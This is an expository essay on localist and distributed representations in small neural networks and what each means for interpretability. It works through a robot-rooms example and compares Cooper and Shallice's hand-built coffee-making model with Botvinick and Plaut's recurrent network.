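# Localist and distributed codes for situations, goals and outcomes in small neural models, and what each does for interpretability

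## Two ways for a network to represent a situation, a goal or an outcome

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units and the connections between them. Each unit has a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Designers arrange the units in layers: an input layer that describes the world, an output layer that gives an answer or an action, and usually one or more hidden layers between them, whose meaning depends on training rather than on the designer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without a hidden layer has no internal representation. Such a network can use only the coding its inputs arrive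 in.

A network that acts has to represent its situation, meaning everything about the agent and its surroundings that matters to the task at one moment. It must also represent its goal, a situation (or a feature of one) that it acts to bring about, and often an outcome, which is what follows an action. In a localist code each of these items has its own unit, so an observer can interpret one activation by itself. In a distributed code each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many items. The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which calls the localist scheme the most straightforward but is mostly a defense of distributed codes.

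The choice between localist and distributed codes affects how easily a person can understand a network's internals, how the network learns, and how it handles new cases. Psychologists have argued about this choice for forty years, and the debate has since extended to language models. Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, tested a small language model with an adjustable setting that moves its internal code between localist and distributed.

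### One situation in four codes

A robot can be in any of four rooms, with or without a key, facing a door that is locked or unlocked, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations. In one of them, the robot is in room 3, holds the key and faces a locked door. Here is that situation in four codes.

| Code | Units | Room 3, key, door locked | What one activation reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot state code | 16 | 0000000000010000 | If on, the whole situation; if off, only that it is one of the other fifteen |
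| Factored localist code | 8 | 0010 10 10 | If on, the value of one variable |
| Binary code | 4 | 10 1 1 | Key or no key, locked or unlocked, or which pair of rooms |
| Rotated binary code | 4 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | Four candidate situations, some with the key and some without |

The one-hot state code has a unit for each complete situation, and only one unit is on at a time. The factored localist code has a unit for each value of each variable: four for the rooms, two for the key ("has key" and "lacks key") and two for the lock ("locked" and "unlocked"). The binary code uses two units for the room (00, 01, 10 or 11), one for the key and one for the lock.

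The rotated code replaces the four binary activations a, b, k and d with (a+b+k+d)/2, (a−b+k−d)/2, (a+b−k−d)/2 and (a−b−k+d)/2. This turns the axes but keeps every distance between situations the same, so the code loses no information. No single unit shows whether the robot has the key, so an observer has to add the first two activations, subtract the other two and halve the result. Here that gives (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1, which means the robot has the key.

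Hinton and colleagues give the information in a two-valued unit that is on with probability p as −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). If all sixteen situations are equally likely, a unit of the one-hot code carries on average about 0.34 bits, a room unit of the factored code 0.81, and a key or door unit a full bit. A rotated unit, which can take five values, carries about 2 bits about the situation, more than any of these, but only 0.22 bits about the key, which is the kind of thing a person would ask about.

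Whether a code is localist or distributed depends on which items it is being judged against, as the binary code shows. Its key unit can be read alone, but each room is a pattern over two units, and each of those units takes part in two rooms. The factored code is localist relative to the values of variables and distributed relative to whole situations, since every situation is a pattern of three active units. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, made this point about the interactive activation model, a well-known model of reading with a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is localist relative to letters and distributed relative to words. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, discussed the same model but concluded that a unit is localist as long as its activity has a meaning on its own, however many higher-level items it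 helps represent. Under both views, an observer of the robot should specify what each unit is supposed to represent.

### One unit per situation, or one unit per value

The one-hot and factored codes are both localist, but the one-hot code grows much faster as variables are added. It needs as many units as the product of the numbers of values the variables can take, while the factored code needs only as many as their sum.

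What the extra units buy is the ability to respond to combinations. Suppose the robot should go to the key hook in two cases: the door is locked and it has no key (to fetch it), or the door is unlocked and it has the key (to hang it back up). Let an action unit fire when its summed input exceeds a threshold T, and connect the factored units directly to it. For any given room, the weights must satisfy

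lacks + locked > T and has + unlocked > T,

lacks + unlocked ≤ T and has + locked ≤ T.

Adding the first pair shows that the four weights must sum to more than 2T, but adding the second shows that they must sum to at most 2T, so no set of weights works. With the one-hot code the problem is trivial, because the designer can connect the eight relevant situation units to the action and leave the other eight unconnected.

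Hinton and colleagues treat this as one form of the binding problem, the failure of a code to specify what goes with what. The other form arises when two things are present at once. If one robot is in room 1 with a key and another is in room 3 without one, the factored code turns on "room 1", "room 3", "has key" and "lacks key". The same units would be on if the robot in room 3 had the key instead. A one-hot code avoids this ambiguity because each active unit stands for a whole situation. But a network doesn't need a unit for every situation. In the key-hook case, two hidden units would be enough, one for "lacks key and locked" and one for "has key and unlocked". Hinton and colleagues concede in their 1986 chapter that it is hard to say in advance which combinations a task will need, and they prefer to let learning find them.

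A factored code generalizes better than a one-hot code. If the robot learns in room 1 that pushing a locked door without a key is useless, a one-hot network changes only the weights leaving one unit, so it has to learn this again in room 2. A factored network also changes the weights leaving "lacks key" and "locked", so part of what it learned carries over. Hinton and colleagues give a similar example about apes. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, if the patterns for the two animals share a part. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections limit the fact to the part of the pattern unique to chimpanzees. Until it gets such corrections, a network can generalize wrongly because of the shared parts.

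Several situations can satisfy the same goal. "Be in room 4" takes one unit in the factored code but four in the one-hot code, because four situations satisfy it. Whatever the code, a network must also keep the goal apart from the present situation. If a single "has key" unit served both, nobody could tell whether the robot had a key or was trying to get one. Hinton and colleagues solve this by giving each role a separate group of units and using distributed patterns within each group, a scheme they describe as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". An observer of such a network may know which units represent the goal without being able to tell what the goal is.

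### Reading, editing and tracing

"Interpretable" can mean several things, so it helps to use three tests. A network passes the reading test if we can tell from its activations what it represents, the editing test if we can change what it represents with a predictable effect, and the tracing test if we can follow how the representation leads to an action.

Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing in the Era*, call a code human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and merely decodable if a procedure can recover the symbols from an obscure vector. The two localist codes for the robot are human-interpretable. The rotated code is perfectly decodable, but only by someone who has the formula or can work it out from examples.

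To change the robot's situation so that it no longer has the key, we turn "has key" off and "lacks key" on in the factored code. In the one-hot code, we also change two units, turning unit 12 off and unit 10 on, but which two we change depends on the room and the door. In the rotated code, all four activations have to change, from (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0, 1). Switching off only the first rotated unit would lower all four underlying binary values by 0.75, and the result would match no situation.

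Real models show the same pattern when damaged. Plaut and McClelland note that removing the one unit for "time" from the interactive activation model leaves it unable to recognize *time* as a word. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with a distributed middle layer of 20 units to turn 20 letter strings into arbitrary patterns of meaning, which it did correctly 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and wiped out none. The network failed 140 of 10,000 tests with a unit missing, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of some other word. A distributed code therefore suits a system that has to survive damage, but it is harder to edit, because changing one unit has small effects in many places and a wrong output can look sensible.

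Tracing is easiest when situation units connect directly to actions, because the weights leaving the active unit fully explain what the robot does. It gets harder when units influence one another. Hinton and colleagues warned that people who wire up a localist network by hand may only think they understand it, because its behavior depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences. I think this is correct, so labeling the units guarantees that we can read what the network represents, but not that we can trace how it produces an action.

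### Selective units and local learning rules

Two other ideas regularly get mixed up with localist codes.

One is selective response, because a unit may respond most strongly to one item without being a code for it. The first rotated unit reaches its highest value, 2, only when the agent is in room 4 with the key in hand and the door locked. Someone who recorded it in only a few situations might well conclude that it detects that situation. Each of the other three rotated units also responds most strongly to a single situation, which leaves twelve of the sixteen situations without such a unit. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, restates a definition from 2000 that calls a model localist for a type of item when every familiar item of that type has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. By this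 definition, the rotated code is not localist for situations. Critics of the definition include Berkeley (2000), who objected in *Some counter-examples to Page's notion of "localist"* that its vague terms let in problematic cases.

A localist unit can also be mistaken for part of a distributed code, because it may respond to many things. Page gives the example of a unit for a great-aunt that becomes fairly active at the sight of a grandmother who looks like her.

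The other idea is a local learning rule, which changes each weight using only information available at that connection, such as the activations of the two units it joins. Backpropagation, the usual way to train networks, is not local because it sends error signals from the output layer back through the network. Whether a learning rule is local does not determine whether a code is localist or distributed. A designer can train the weights leaving one-hot units by backpropagation, and a distributed memory can store patterns by strengthening connections between units that are active together. Psychologists on both sides have claimed that their models can learn in biologically plausible ways. *Sticking to the manifesto*, Page's answer to his commentators, lists biologically plausible learning among the merits of localist models, while Plaut and McClelland argued in *Stipulating Versus Discovering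 Representations* that distributed networks can learn by procedures more plausible than backpropagation and functionally equivalent to it.

### The dispute in psychology

Besides generalization, Hinton and colleagues had two main arguments for distributed codes. The first is that they make it easier to add new concepts. A localist network must detect that a concept is new and then find a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that any unit connects to a particular set of six others is about one in a million. A distributed network can add the concept by slightly changing many weights, without a spare unit.

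Their other, less intuitive argument is about precision. Suppose the robot's position is a point in a continuous space of k dimensions instead of one of four rooms. With one unit for each small, separate zone, accuracy grows only as the kth root of the number of units. With n large, overlapping zones of radius r, it grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), because a moving point crosses more boundaries when the zones are bigger. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy of the combined code by 32, even though each unit alone locates the robot less precisely. They noted that this method fails when many points crowd together, and that it helps only if neighboring points should have similar effects. It would poorly suit a robot that must respond very differently to two adjacent spots on either side of a wall.

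The psychologist Mike Page made the localist reply in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto* (2000). He counted a model as localist if it contained localist representations somewhere, typically of the items the theory is about. A localist model of word recognition should therefore have word units, but it may also use distributed codes at lower levels. Page argued against models that are distributed throughout. He claimed that localist models, among other advantages, are insensitive to interference, where learning new items damages old ones, and have greater explanatory value. One commentary, *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), went further and held that clarity was the most important difference, because distributed representations are "normally closed to theoretical interpretation".

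Plaut and McClelland thought the real issue was whether a theorist should stipulate representations or let a network discover them. They argued that stipulation gives the theorist too much freedom. Page had added three assumptions to make a localist model show age-of-acquisition effects (the advantage of words learned early in life), but without them the same framework would have predicted no such effects, so it explained neither result. They also argued that the absence of interference in localist learning counted against Page's position. Networks trained by backpropagation lose old knowledge when they learn new material quickly and in sequence, which would explain why the brain has a fast learning system in the hippocampus and a slow one in the cortex. If localist learning avoids this problem, the division of labor has no explanation.

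Much of this is irrelevant to someone who wants to understand a machine. Page had complained that distributed representations are hard to manipulate in the way localist ones can be. Plaut and McClelland agreed but considered this a virtue, because a modeler who cannot adjust the representations by hand can find out whether the principles alone suffice. That is a good reason to prefer discovered codes in a theory of the mind, but the same property makes it hard for an engineer to change a robot's goal.

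Two of their other objections do carry over. They said that localist models generalize largely because the patterns feeding the localist units are distributed and already have the right similarities, and that Page did not show how a network would acquire those similarities. They also asked when a network should create a new unit, for example whether a reader who meets the misspelling "ANTARTICA" should acquire a separate unit for it.

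A grandmother cell is a supposed single neuron that represents one's grandmother. The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin introduced the name in 1969, but the idea is older. Quian Quiroga (2013) writes that the physiologist Charles Sherrington considered "pontifical" nerve cells in 1940 but rejected them in favor of a "million-fold democracy". Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, credits Jerzy Konorski with the first prediction that single neurons respond to things as complex as faces. Hardly anyone defended the idea for decades, until *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, challenged the assumption that knowledge in the mind and brain is distributed.

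Plaut and McClelland used a slice of toast to argue against localist codes. Bowers presumably recognized the toast he had for breakfast, but he had never seen that slice before, so he could not already have had a unit for it. A unit for toast in general would treat slices alike even if they differed in bread, browning or Marmite, and some of those differences will matter in some context. If every slice has its own unit, recognizing a new one draws on many units together, which they said is no longer a localist representation. Bowers replied in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory only ever covered familiar categories. In that theory, a neuron responds most strongly to one category and less to similar ones, and recognition occurs when its response passes a threshold. A particular tulip needs its own unit only if the person can tell it from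 other tulips.

This seems to me a fair answer about what the theory says, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone or something still has to list the categories. The robot's designer has done so, and sixteen units cover everything. But if the door is left ajar, the designer has to decide whether that is a seventeenth situation or a case of "unlocked".

Recordings from neurons have not settled whether the brain uses localist or distributed codes. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 monkey neurons and reported in 1996 that the number of faces the neurons' activity could distinguish grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page reproduced the exponential growth in a simulated localist network with 110 face patterns. Units that respond in a graded way to faces like their own can together identify many faces, including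 ones that no unit codes for. Plaut and McClelland discount as evidence for localist coding a neuron, one of 850, that responded strongly to one face out of 27, because nobody could test it on all possible faces. They cite an estimate that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, may respond to 50 to 150 different objects.

A single neuron can still be useful to an observer. Roy describes an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which epilepsy patients looked at two superimposed pictures and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the display based on the firing of four neurons, each selective for a different picture. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. This shows that neurons can be read within a known set of alternatives before anyone has established what the code is. Roy takes it as proof that such cells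 have meaning on their own, but the experimenters had picked neurons that separated four particular pictures, and a neuron that also responded to a hundred others would have worked just as well.

Nearly all of these arguments concern words, faces and objects. In a commentary on the manifesto, Shastri (2000) was sympathetic to the localist approach but complained that Page's version was too restrictive and did not address "events, situations, actions, and plans". These have parts that are related in particular ways and, in the case of plans, ordered in time, so a model must represent that structure as well as give each item a unit.

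## A coffee-making network with one node for each routine

*Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) describes a localist model of actions and plans, of the kind Shastri had asked for. The program makes instant coffee on a simulated breakfast tray and has one node (the paper's word for a unit) for each routine, from "prepare instant coffee" down to "pick up".

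The program implements a theory that Norman and Shallice had described in 1980, but only in words. In that theory, stored routines compete for control of behavior through a process called contention scheduling. A separate supervisory system intervenes when a task is new or needs deliberate control. Cooper and Shallice chose coffee because Schwartz and colleagues had filmed a man with frontal brain damage, known as HH, through 28 hospital breakfasts. This let them damage the model and compare its mistakes with his.

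The nodes work by interactive activation, as in the reading model of the previous section. They excite and inhibit one another over many cycles until one node in each set of competing nodes is clearly more active than the others. The coffee model has to settle, act and move on twelve times per cup, whereas the reading model settles once per word.

### Schemas, objects and hands

The main network contains 22 schemas, or stored routines for reaching a goal such as "this mug of coffee is sweet". Layers of schemas alternate with layers of goals. A schema needs all of its subgoals to be achieved, while a goal needs only one of the schemas below it, so either "add sugar from bowl" or "add sugar from packet" will sweeten the coffee. Goals have nodes in the diagram but no activation. They mainly determine which schemas compete, since two schemas compete if they serve the same goal or share a subgoal.

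A second network represents the 13 objects on the tray. Each object has three activations, one for each role it might play (source, target or implement), so the spoon can be highly active as an implement while the mug is highly active as a target. The third network has two nodes, one for each hand.

That makes 22 + 39 + 2 = 63 activations, each with a meaning of its own, in a factored localist code.

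### How a node gains and loses activation

Four influences act on a schema in every cycle, along with a little random noise that breaks ties.

- **Top-down:** if the schema's parent is in control, the schema receives the parent's activation divided by the number of the parent's subgoals.
- **Environmental:** the schema receives excitation from the objects and hands it could use, to the extent that they are above their resting level, and inhibition from those below it.
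- **Lateral:** each rival subtracts an amount equal to its own activation minus the resting level.
- **Self:** the schema adds its own activation to its input, until its work is done. Then the sign flips and it subtracts the same amount.

Three parameters set the proportions in which these influences mix. One of them matters later: the top-down share w, which weights the two outside influences as w × top-down + (1 − w) × environmental. (The paper's name for it is Internal:External.) The mixed input then changes the activation A by the rule

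A(next) = f(0.8 × f⁻¹(A) + input),

where f is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.1, the resting level, when nothing comes in. In effect each node keeps a running total of its input and loses a fifth of it every cycle, so a node without input drifts back to rest instead of dropping at once.

When a schema's activation passes 0.6, the model selects it. A selected high-level schema begins to excite its parts, and a selected bottom-level schema triggers an action. Cooper and Shallice found that the exact threshold matters little between 0.5 and 0.95. Below that range the model selects schemas before the competition between them is resolved, and above it the model tends to select nothing.

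Order comes from conditions attached to the subgoals. A precondition must hold before a subgoal can begin, and a postcondition marks it as achieved. Cooper (2007), in *Tool use and related errors in ideational apraxia*, gives the example of lighting a match, where the last subgoal can begin only when one hand holds an unused match and the other a closed matchbox. Top-down excitation reaches the schema for a subgoal only if the subgoal's preconditions have been met and it has not yet been achieved. These conditions influence which schema wins the competition but don't guarantee it, because strong enough excitation from the environment can still push a schema over the threshold at the wrong time.

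### Adding sugar from the bowl

In the run that Cooper and Shallice print in full, the model takes 397 cycles to make a cup. It selects "prepare instant coffee" at cycle 6 and first adds coffee from a packet. At cycle 198 it selects "add sugar from bowl", which has four subgoals: hold a suitable implement, fill it, empty it into the mug and discard it.

| Cycles | Selected schema | Action | Why this schema is ahead |
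|---|---|---|---|
| 222–226 | Pick up | Picks up spoon with left hand | The other three actions need something in the hand |
| 242–245 | Dip spoon | Dips spoon into sugar bowl | The hand now holds an empty spoon |
| 249–255 | Empty spoon | Empties spoon into mug | The spoon is now full |
| 268–277 | Put down | Puts down spoon | The sugar is in the mug, so its precondition holds |

The order of actions depends largely on the environment. At cycle 198 the model's hands are empty, so "pick up" is the only one of the four actions that is physically possible and the only one that gets support from the objects. The model picks up the suitable object that is most active in the role specified by the parent schema. Here the parent is "add sugar from bowl", which specifies an implement and has been exciting the spoon in that role, so the model picks up the spoon. If the parent had been "add sugar from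 packet", which specifies a source, the same "pick up" node would have led the model to pick up the packet.

Once the spoon is in the hand, it is also physically possible to put it straight back down. A precondition prevents this by blocking top-down excitation to "put down" until the sugar is in the mug.

Each action ends because its schema inhibits itself. A bottom-level schema has no subgoals to achieve, so its self-influence turns negative as soon as the model selects it. "Dip spoon" starts to suppress itself at cycle 242, and three cycles later its activation has fallen below a rival's. The model then deselects it and marks its goal as achieved in the parent schema, "add sugar from bowl". Once all four of the parent's goals are achieved, its self-influence also turns negative, and the model deselects it at cycle 285, eight cycles after "put down".

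### Reading the plot

Cooper and Shallice plot the activation of every schema against time. Each schema's activation peaks when it is selected, and the broad peak of a high-level schema spans the narrow peaks of its parts. At cycle 242, for example, "dip spoon", "add sugar from bowl" and "prepare instant coffee" are all selected, so a reader can tell that the model is dipping the spoon to add sugar as part of making coffee. The "pick up" node peaks three times, at cycles 61, 222 and 327, and the schema above it shows whether the purpose each time is coffee, sugar or milk.

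The plot for objects is just as easy to read. Irrelevant objects, such as the salt packet and the juice, stay below the resting activation of 0.1. Useful objects that are not in use lie in a middle band, and the source in use has the highest activation. At cycle 103, when the model pours the coffee into the mug, the empty packet's activation starts to fall toward the lowest band. The mug's activation as a source starts to rise because it now contains coffee.

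Between cycles 255 and 268 no bottom-level schema is selected, and the plotted curves do not directly show that the sugar is already in the mug. That information is in the list of achieved subgoals, which is separate from the activations. The list is also easy to read, but it is conventional programming.

Reading the nodes is most useful when the model makes mistakes. Under one kind of mild damage, it seemed to leave out the milk and repeat actions for adding sugar. The scoring system, which used only behavior, counted an omission and several sequence errors. The internal state showed only one mistake. The model was running its routine for adding milk but had picked up the sugar packet instead of the carton, and then used the packet for the rest of the subtask. Cooper and Shallice point out that an observer could not have distinguished these cases from behavior alone.

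### Changing a goal and following its effects

In Norman and Shallice's theory, the supervisory system influences behavior only by exciting or inhibiting schema nodes directly, and an operator can edit the model the same way. In the equations, triggering a goal sets the top-down influence on the schemas that serve it to 1, whereas "add sugar from bowl" can give each of its parts at most 0.25 because it divides its activation among four subgoals. To make the model sweeten the coffee, an operator triggers the sweetening goal and lets the bowl and packet schemas compete. To make it use the packet, the operator excites the packet schema's node. Both changes are easy to specify, and their intended effects are clear from the labels.

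The effect is not guaranteed, because top-down excitation is only one of four influences and the operator cannot supply a missing spoon. The supervisory system in this model is little more than a term in an equation. Cooper and Shallice left its other functions, such as noticing and correcting errors, for later work, and all their reported runs have the same overall goal of making a cup of coffee. The editing test therefore rests more on the model's design than on experiments that changed its goal partway through a run.

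Within a single cycle, an observer can trace why a schema crossed the threshold by listing the contributions of its parent, the objects, its rivals and itself. Predicting the behavior of the whole system is harder. When Cooper and Shallice raised the top-down share w from zero, the model at first only picked objects up and put them down. Between 0.35 and 0.5, it usually completed one or more subtasks properly. Around 0.57 this structure disappeared, and above that value the behavior became orderly. No one would have predicted from the labels alone that more top-down control could make the model less organized. This result supports the warning by Hinton and colleagues about hand-wired localist networks.

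### Damaged models and damaged people

Cooper and Shallice simulated brain damage by moving parameters outside their normal range, leaving all the nodes in place. Schwartz and colleagues had proposed that HH's errors came from weakened top-down control, which in the model means a lower w. Cooper and Shallice ran 50 attempts at each value of w from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and stopped any attempt that reached 2,500 cycles.

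The model performed without errors only when w was between 0.75 and 0.95. Between 0.6 and 0.75, it resembled the patients in several ways. Its performance varied widely between attempts, as did that of HH, who took anywhere from 10 to 40 actions to make his coffee. When w was about 0.6, the proportion of its actions that contributed nothing to the next step was similar to HH's. It also left out steps, repeated others and toyed with objects, as did a second patient, JK.

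But the model almost never used the wrong object as HH did. He put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each. Cooper and Shallice suggest that he was eating a whole breakfast, so schemas for other foods may have interfered, or that he had a second deficit, in the links from schemas to objects. When they weakened those links and added noise, the model poured the cereal bowl into the mug. The second explanation is plausible, but it requires an extra kind of damage to account for HH's most noticeable error.

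The model also never showed recurrent perseveration, the error of returning to a finished subtask after doing something else. One patient studied by Humphreys and Forde made this error often, for example by adding milk to the same cup of tea again. The model avoids it because a subgoal, once marked as achieved, stays marked until the parent schema ends. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, add that the model failed to reproduce a pattern across patients, in which omissions make up a growing share of errors as the overall error rate rises. They also object that the model needs different kinds of damage to produce different kinds of slips.

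Changing a different parameter gave a more striking match to patients' behaviour. People with Parkinson's disease are often slow to begin an action but then carry it out at nearly normal speed. Cooper and Shallice reduced the weight of self-excitation, relative to inhibition from rivals, from 0.55 to 0.27. The average time before the first action rose from 113 cycles to 1,439, while the time for the rest of the task rose only from 390 to 445. At the start several schemas are almost equally active, and self-excitation separates them. The effect vanished when the model had to add coffee first, which led to the prediction that patients will be less slow when the order of actions is fixed.

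Later work explained HH's disorder differently. In *The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living*, Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) compared three kinds of damage and found that general noise in the schema network explained the disorder best. Weak top-down control fitted a related condition, in which patients use whatever objects are in front of them. Cooper then applied the extended model to five other tasks and matched the error profiles of two individual patients by disturbing the model's representations of objects. The same framework, with every node labeled, supported two different explanations of one disorder within five years. The labels made these explanations easy to state and compare, but were not evidence that either was true of the brain.

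### What the labels depend on

The model is readable because its designers assigned each node its meaning. They chose the schemas, connected each one to its subgoals and decided which objects should trigger it. They also restricted which objects each action may take, so that the model cannot pour a container into itself. Nothing in the network is learned. Botvinick and Plaut doubt that learning would be easy to add, because a network must identify where a sequence begins and ends to form a node for it, and people often need to know the sequence already to find those boundaries.

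The model also checks goals symbolically. Cooper and Shallice describe it as a hybrid of continuous activations and all-or-none flags, and the flags do much to keep actions in order. Botvinick and Plaut object that Cooper and Shallice give no mechanism for this gating, so the model assumes part of the ability it is supposed to explain. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but less serious for an engineer, who may only need the gating to work.

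What the checklist records is a more serious concern for an engineer. The model marks a subgoal as done when it deselects the schema for it, without checking whether the goal has been reached. In the case of the missing milk, the rules would mark the milk as added although the model had used the sugar packet, so an observer could easily read the entry and wrongly conclude that the coffee contained milk.

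### The waiter's three customers

Botvinick and Plaut also object to the choice of nodes. A waiter might have three regular customers, one who takes no sugar in his coffee, one who takes one scoop and one who takes two. If the model has a single node for adding sugar, the amount cannot vary with the customer. If it has several, it does not represent them as versions of one routine that share most of their structure. The same problem arises one level up, where the model needs either one schema for making coffee or a separate one for each customer.

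Separate schema nodes in Cooper and Shallice's model can still have something in common, because the model allows several schemas to serve one goal and share their parts. A two-scoop schema could use the same "dip spoon" and "empty spoon" nodes as a one-scoop schema, only twice, and the supervisory system could favor one of the schemas when a particular customer sits down. But sharing parts doesn't let the model represent what the schemas have in common. Cooper and Shallice acknowledged a gap of this kind in their 2000 paper: nothing in the network marks adding coffee from a packet and adding sugar from a packet as two cases of emptying a packet into something. They expected to be able to add a level for such general actions without fundamental changes.

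For an observer, the waiter's problem is again the choice between one-hot and factored codes. If every version has its own node, the number of nodes multiplies when customers also differ over milk and cup size, and a designer who changes the sugar routine has to change it in every version. A separate node for "two scoops" avoids this but brings back the binding problem, because the network has to tie "two" to the sugar and not to the milk. The object network solves a similar problem by giving each object a separate activation for each role, and the same method could perhaps work for amounts.

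In 2006, Cooper and Shallice published a detailed critique defending their strict hierarchy. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of implementation for fundamental theoretical issues. There is some evidence that people are more flexible than a store of habits would suggest. In two experiments described in the thesis *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and their choices depended on more than which steps had occurred together in the past. These results fit a model in which a supervisor can excite schemas directly, but they do not show that the brain has a node for each schema. To solve the waiter's problem, Botvinick and Plaut gave up such nodes and trained a recurrent network to make the coffee.

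## A coffee-making network with no units for goals

Botvinick and Plaut's network makes coffee for all three of the waiter's customers without a mistake, although it has no unit for adding sugar, making coffee or any other routine. For this test, they added three input units, one for each order, and turned on the one for the current order at the first step only. Orders for one scoop and two don't require different actions until step 21, when the network has just poured sugar into the cup and must either stir or go back to the bowl. By then the order has been missing from the input for nearly twenty steps, so whatever still distinguishes the two orders must be in the hidden layer, whose units have no labels.

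### Labels at both ends

The main version of the network makes coffee or tea. Its input units describe the object it is looking at and the object in its hand. The first object has 18 units for visible features such as "cup", "packet", "torn" and "brown liquid", and the second has a matching set plus one unit for an empty hand. Two more input units represent the instructions "make coffee" and "make tea". The output layer has 19 units, one for each action. Seven of the actions turn the network's gaze to a particular object, and nearly all the others do something to the object in view, with the held object as the tool, so a single "pour" unit can serve for coffee, sugar and cream.

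All 58 input and output units have labels, and they form a factored localist code. The units "packet", "paper" and "untorn" together represent an unopened packet of sugar, but an observer can read each one separately. Botvinick and Plaut say they gave each action its own unit only for convenience. The hidden layer, which has 50 units between the inputs and the outputs, is the distributed part of the network.

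This layer feeds back on itself, a design known as a simple recurrent network. At each step, every hidden unit receives the current input and also the activations of the hidden units from the step before. If x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the pattern over the hidden units, then

h(t) = f(W·x(t) + R·h(t−1)),

where W and R hold the weights and f squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. The most active output unit determines the action. A small program then works out what the action does to the objects on the tray, and the result becomes the next input.

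The feedback solves a problem that the psychologist Karl Lashley raised in 1951. The same action can occur in many sequences and be followed by a different action in each, so an actor needs some record of the wider context. In the training sequences, for example, four different actions can be correct when a cup of brown liquid is in view and a spoon is in hand.

| What has happened so far | Correct next action |
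|---|---|
| Coffee: grounds poured in but not stirred | Stir |
| Coffee: grounds stirred in | Look at the sugar or at the cream carton |
| Coffee: grounds and sugar stirred in | Look at the cream carton |
| Tea: sugar stirred in | Put down the spoon |

The input x(t) is identical in every row, so only h(t−1) can make the difference.

### Training on six sequences

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of making coffee, each 37 steps long. The versions differed in whether sugar was added before or after cream and whether it came from a bowl or a packet. They also trained the network on two versions of making tea, each 20 steps long, with the same two sources of sugar but no cream.

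The training set also included 267 single-step examples, one for every physically possible arrangement of the objects in view and in hand. The correct output for each was the full set of actions that someone might plausibly take in that situation. These examples represented a lifetime of handling objects and taught the network, for instance, that it can put something down only if it is holding something.

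Each pass through the training set included every coffee sequence twice and every tea sequence four times. The instruction unit was on in half of these cases, but only at the first step. After each step, the network received the input that would have followed the correct action, regardless of which action it had chosen. Backpropagation adjusted the weights at the end of each sequence. Training lasted 20,000 passes, or 320,000 sequences, though the network was choosing correctly by about halfway through.

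The network then ran unaided 300 times and made no errors. When told to make coffee, it always produced one of the four versions. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. Those runs differed only in the random activations that Botvinick and Plaut gave the hidden units at the start, so these activations must have determined which drink the network made, and an observer who saw only the first input could not have predicted it.

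### Reading 50 unlabeled units

Each step of a task corresponds to a point in a space with 50 dimensions, one for each hidden unit, and the steps together form a path. Botvinick and Plaut drew these paths with multidimensional scaling, which arranges the points on a flat page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. Readers can interpret which points lie close together, but the axes have no meaning.

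Botvinick and Plaut first compared the 11 steps of adding sugar from a packet in coffee and in tea. The objects and the correct actions are the same in both drinks, so the labeled units don't show which drink is being made. The two paths through the hidden space had nearly the same shape, but one was slightly displaced from the other. The pattern mostly reflects the current step, and a small shift reflects the drink. They call this "shading", a term borrowed from earlier work.

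The 11 steps of adding cream also had two paths, one for cream before sugar and one for cream after it. The difference between these paths was the network's only record of whether sugar had been added, since sugar is invisible once it is in the cup. In the network trained for the waiter, the paths for one scoop and two scoops ran close together wherever the steps were the same. The network thus represented the two routines as versions of each other, which separate schema nodes could not do.

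In Cooper and Shallice's hand-built model, an observer can read the current routine from the schema nodes and the finished subtasks from a separate list. In the recurrent network, the current step, the drink and the history share 50 units. To recover any of them, the observer needs patterns from other runs where the drink and the history were known.

Botvinick and Plaut tested whether the small shift affects what the network does, which a plot of distances also cannot establish. They ran the test at the end of adding sugar, when the correct action is to put down the spoon if the network is making tea and to look at the cream carton if it is making coffee. They held the input constant and replaced the hidden pattern with a series of blends that moved gradually from the tea pattern toward the coffee pattern. Along the way, the activation of "put down" fell and that of "look at the carton" rose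 until it was the higher of the two. The shift therefore determines whether cream comes next.

This is an edit in the sense used here, since changing the representation had the effect its interpretation predicts. But it took more work than exciting a labeled node, because the experimenters needed recordings of both patterns from exactly this step. They also measured the effect on only one choice of action, not on making a whole drink.

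The point where the choice flips depends on the training data. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with coffee and tea in different proportions. The pattern had to move further toward coffee before the network reached for the cream when tea had been five times as common as coffee, and less far when coffee had been five times as common. So the same blend of tea and coffee patterns can lead to different actions in two networks with the same design.

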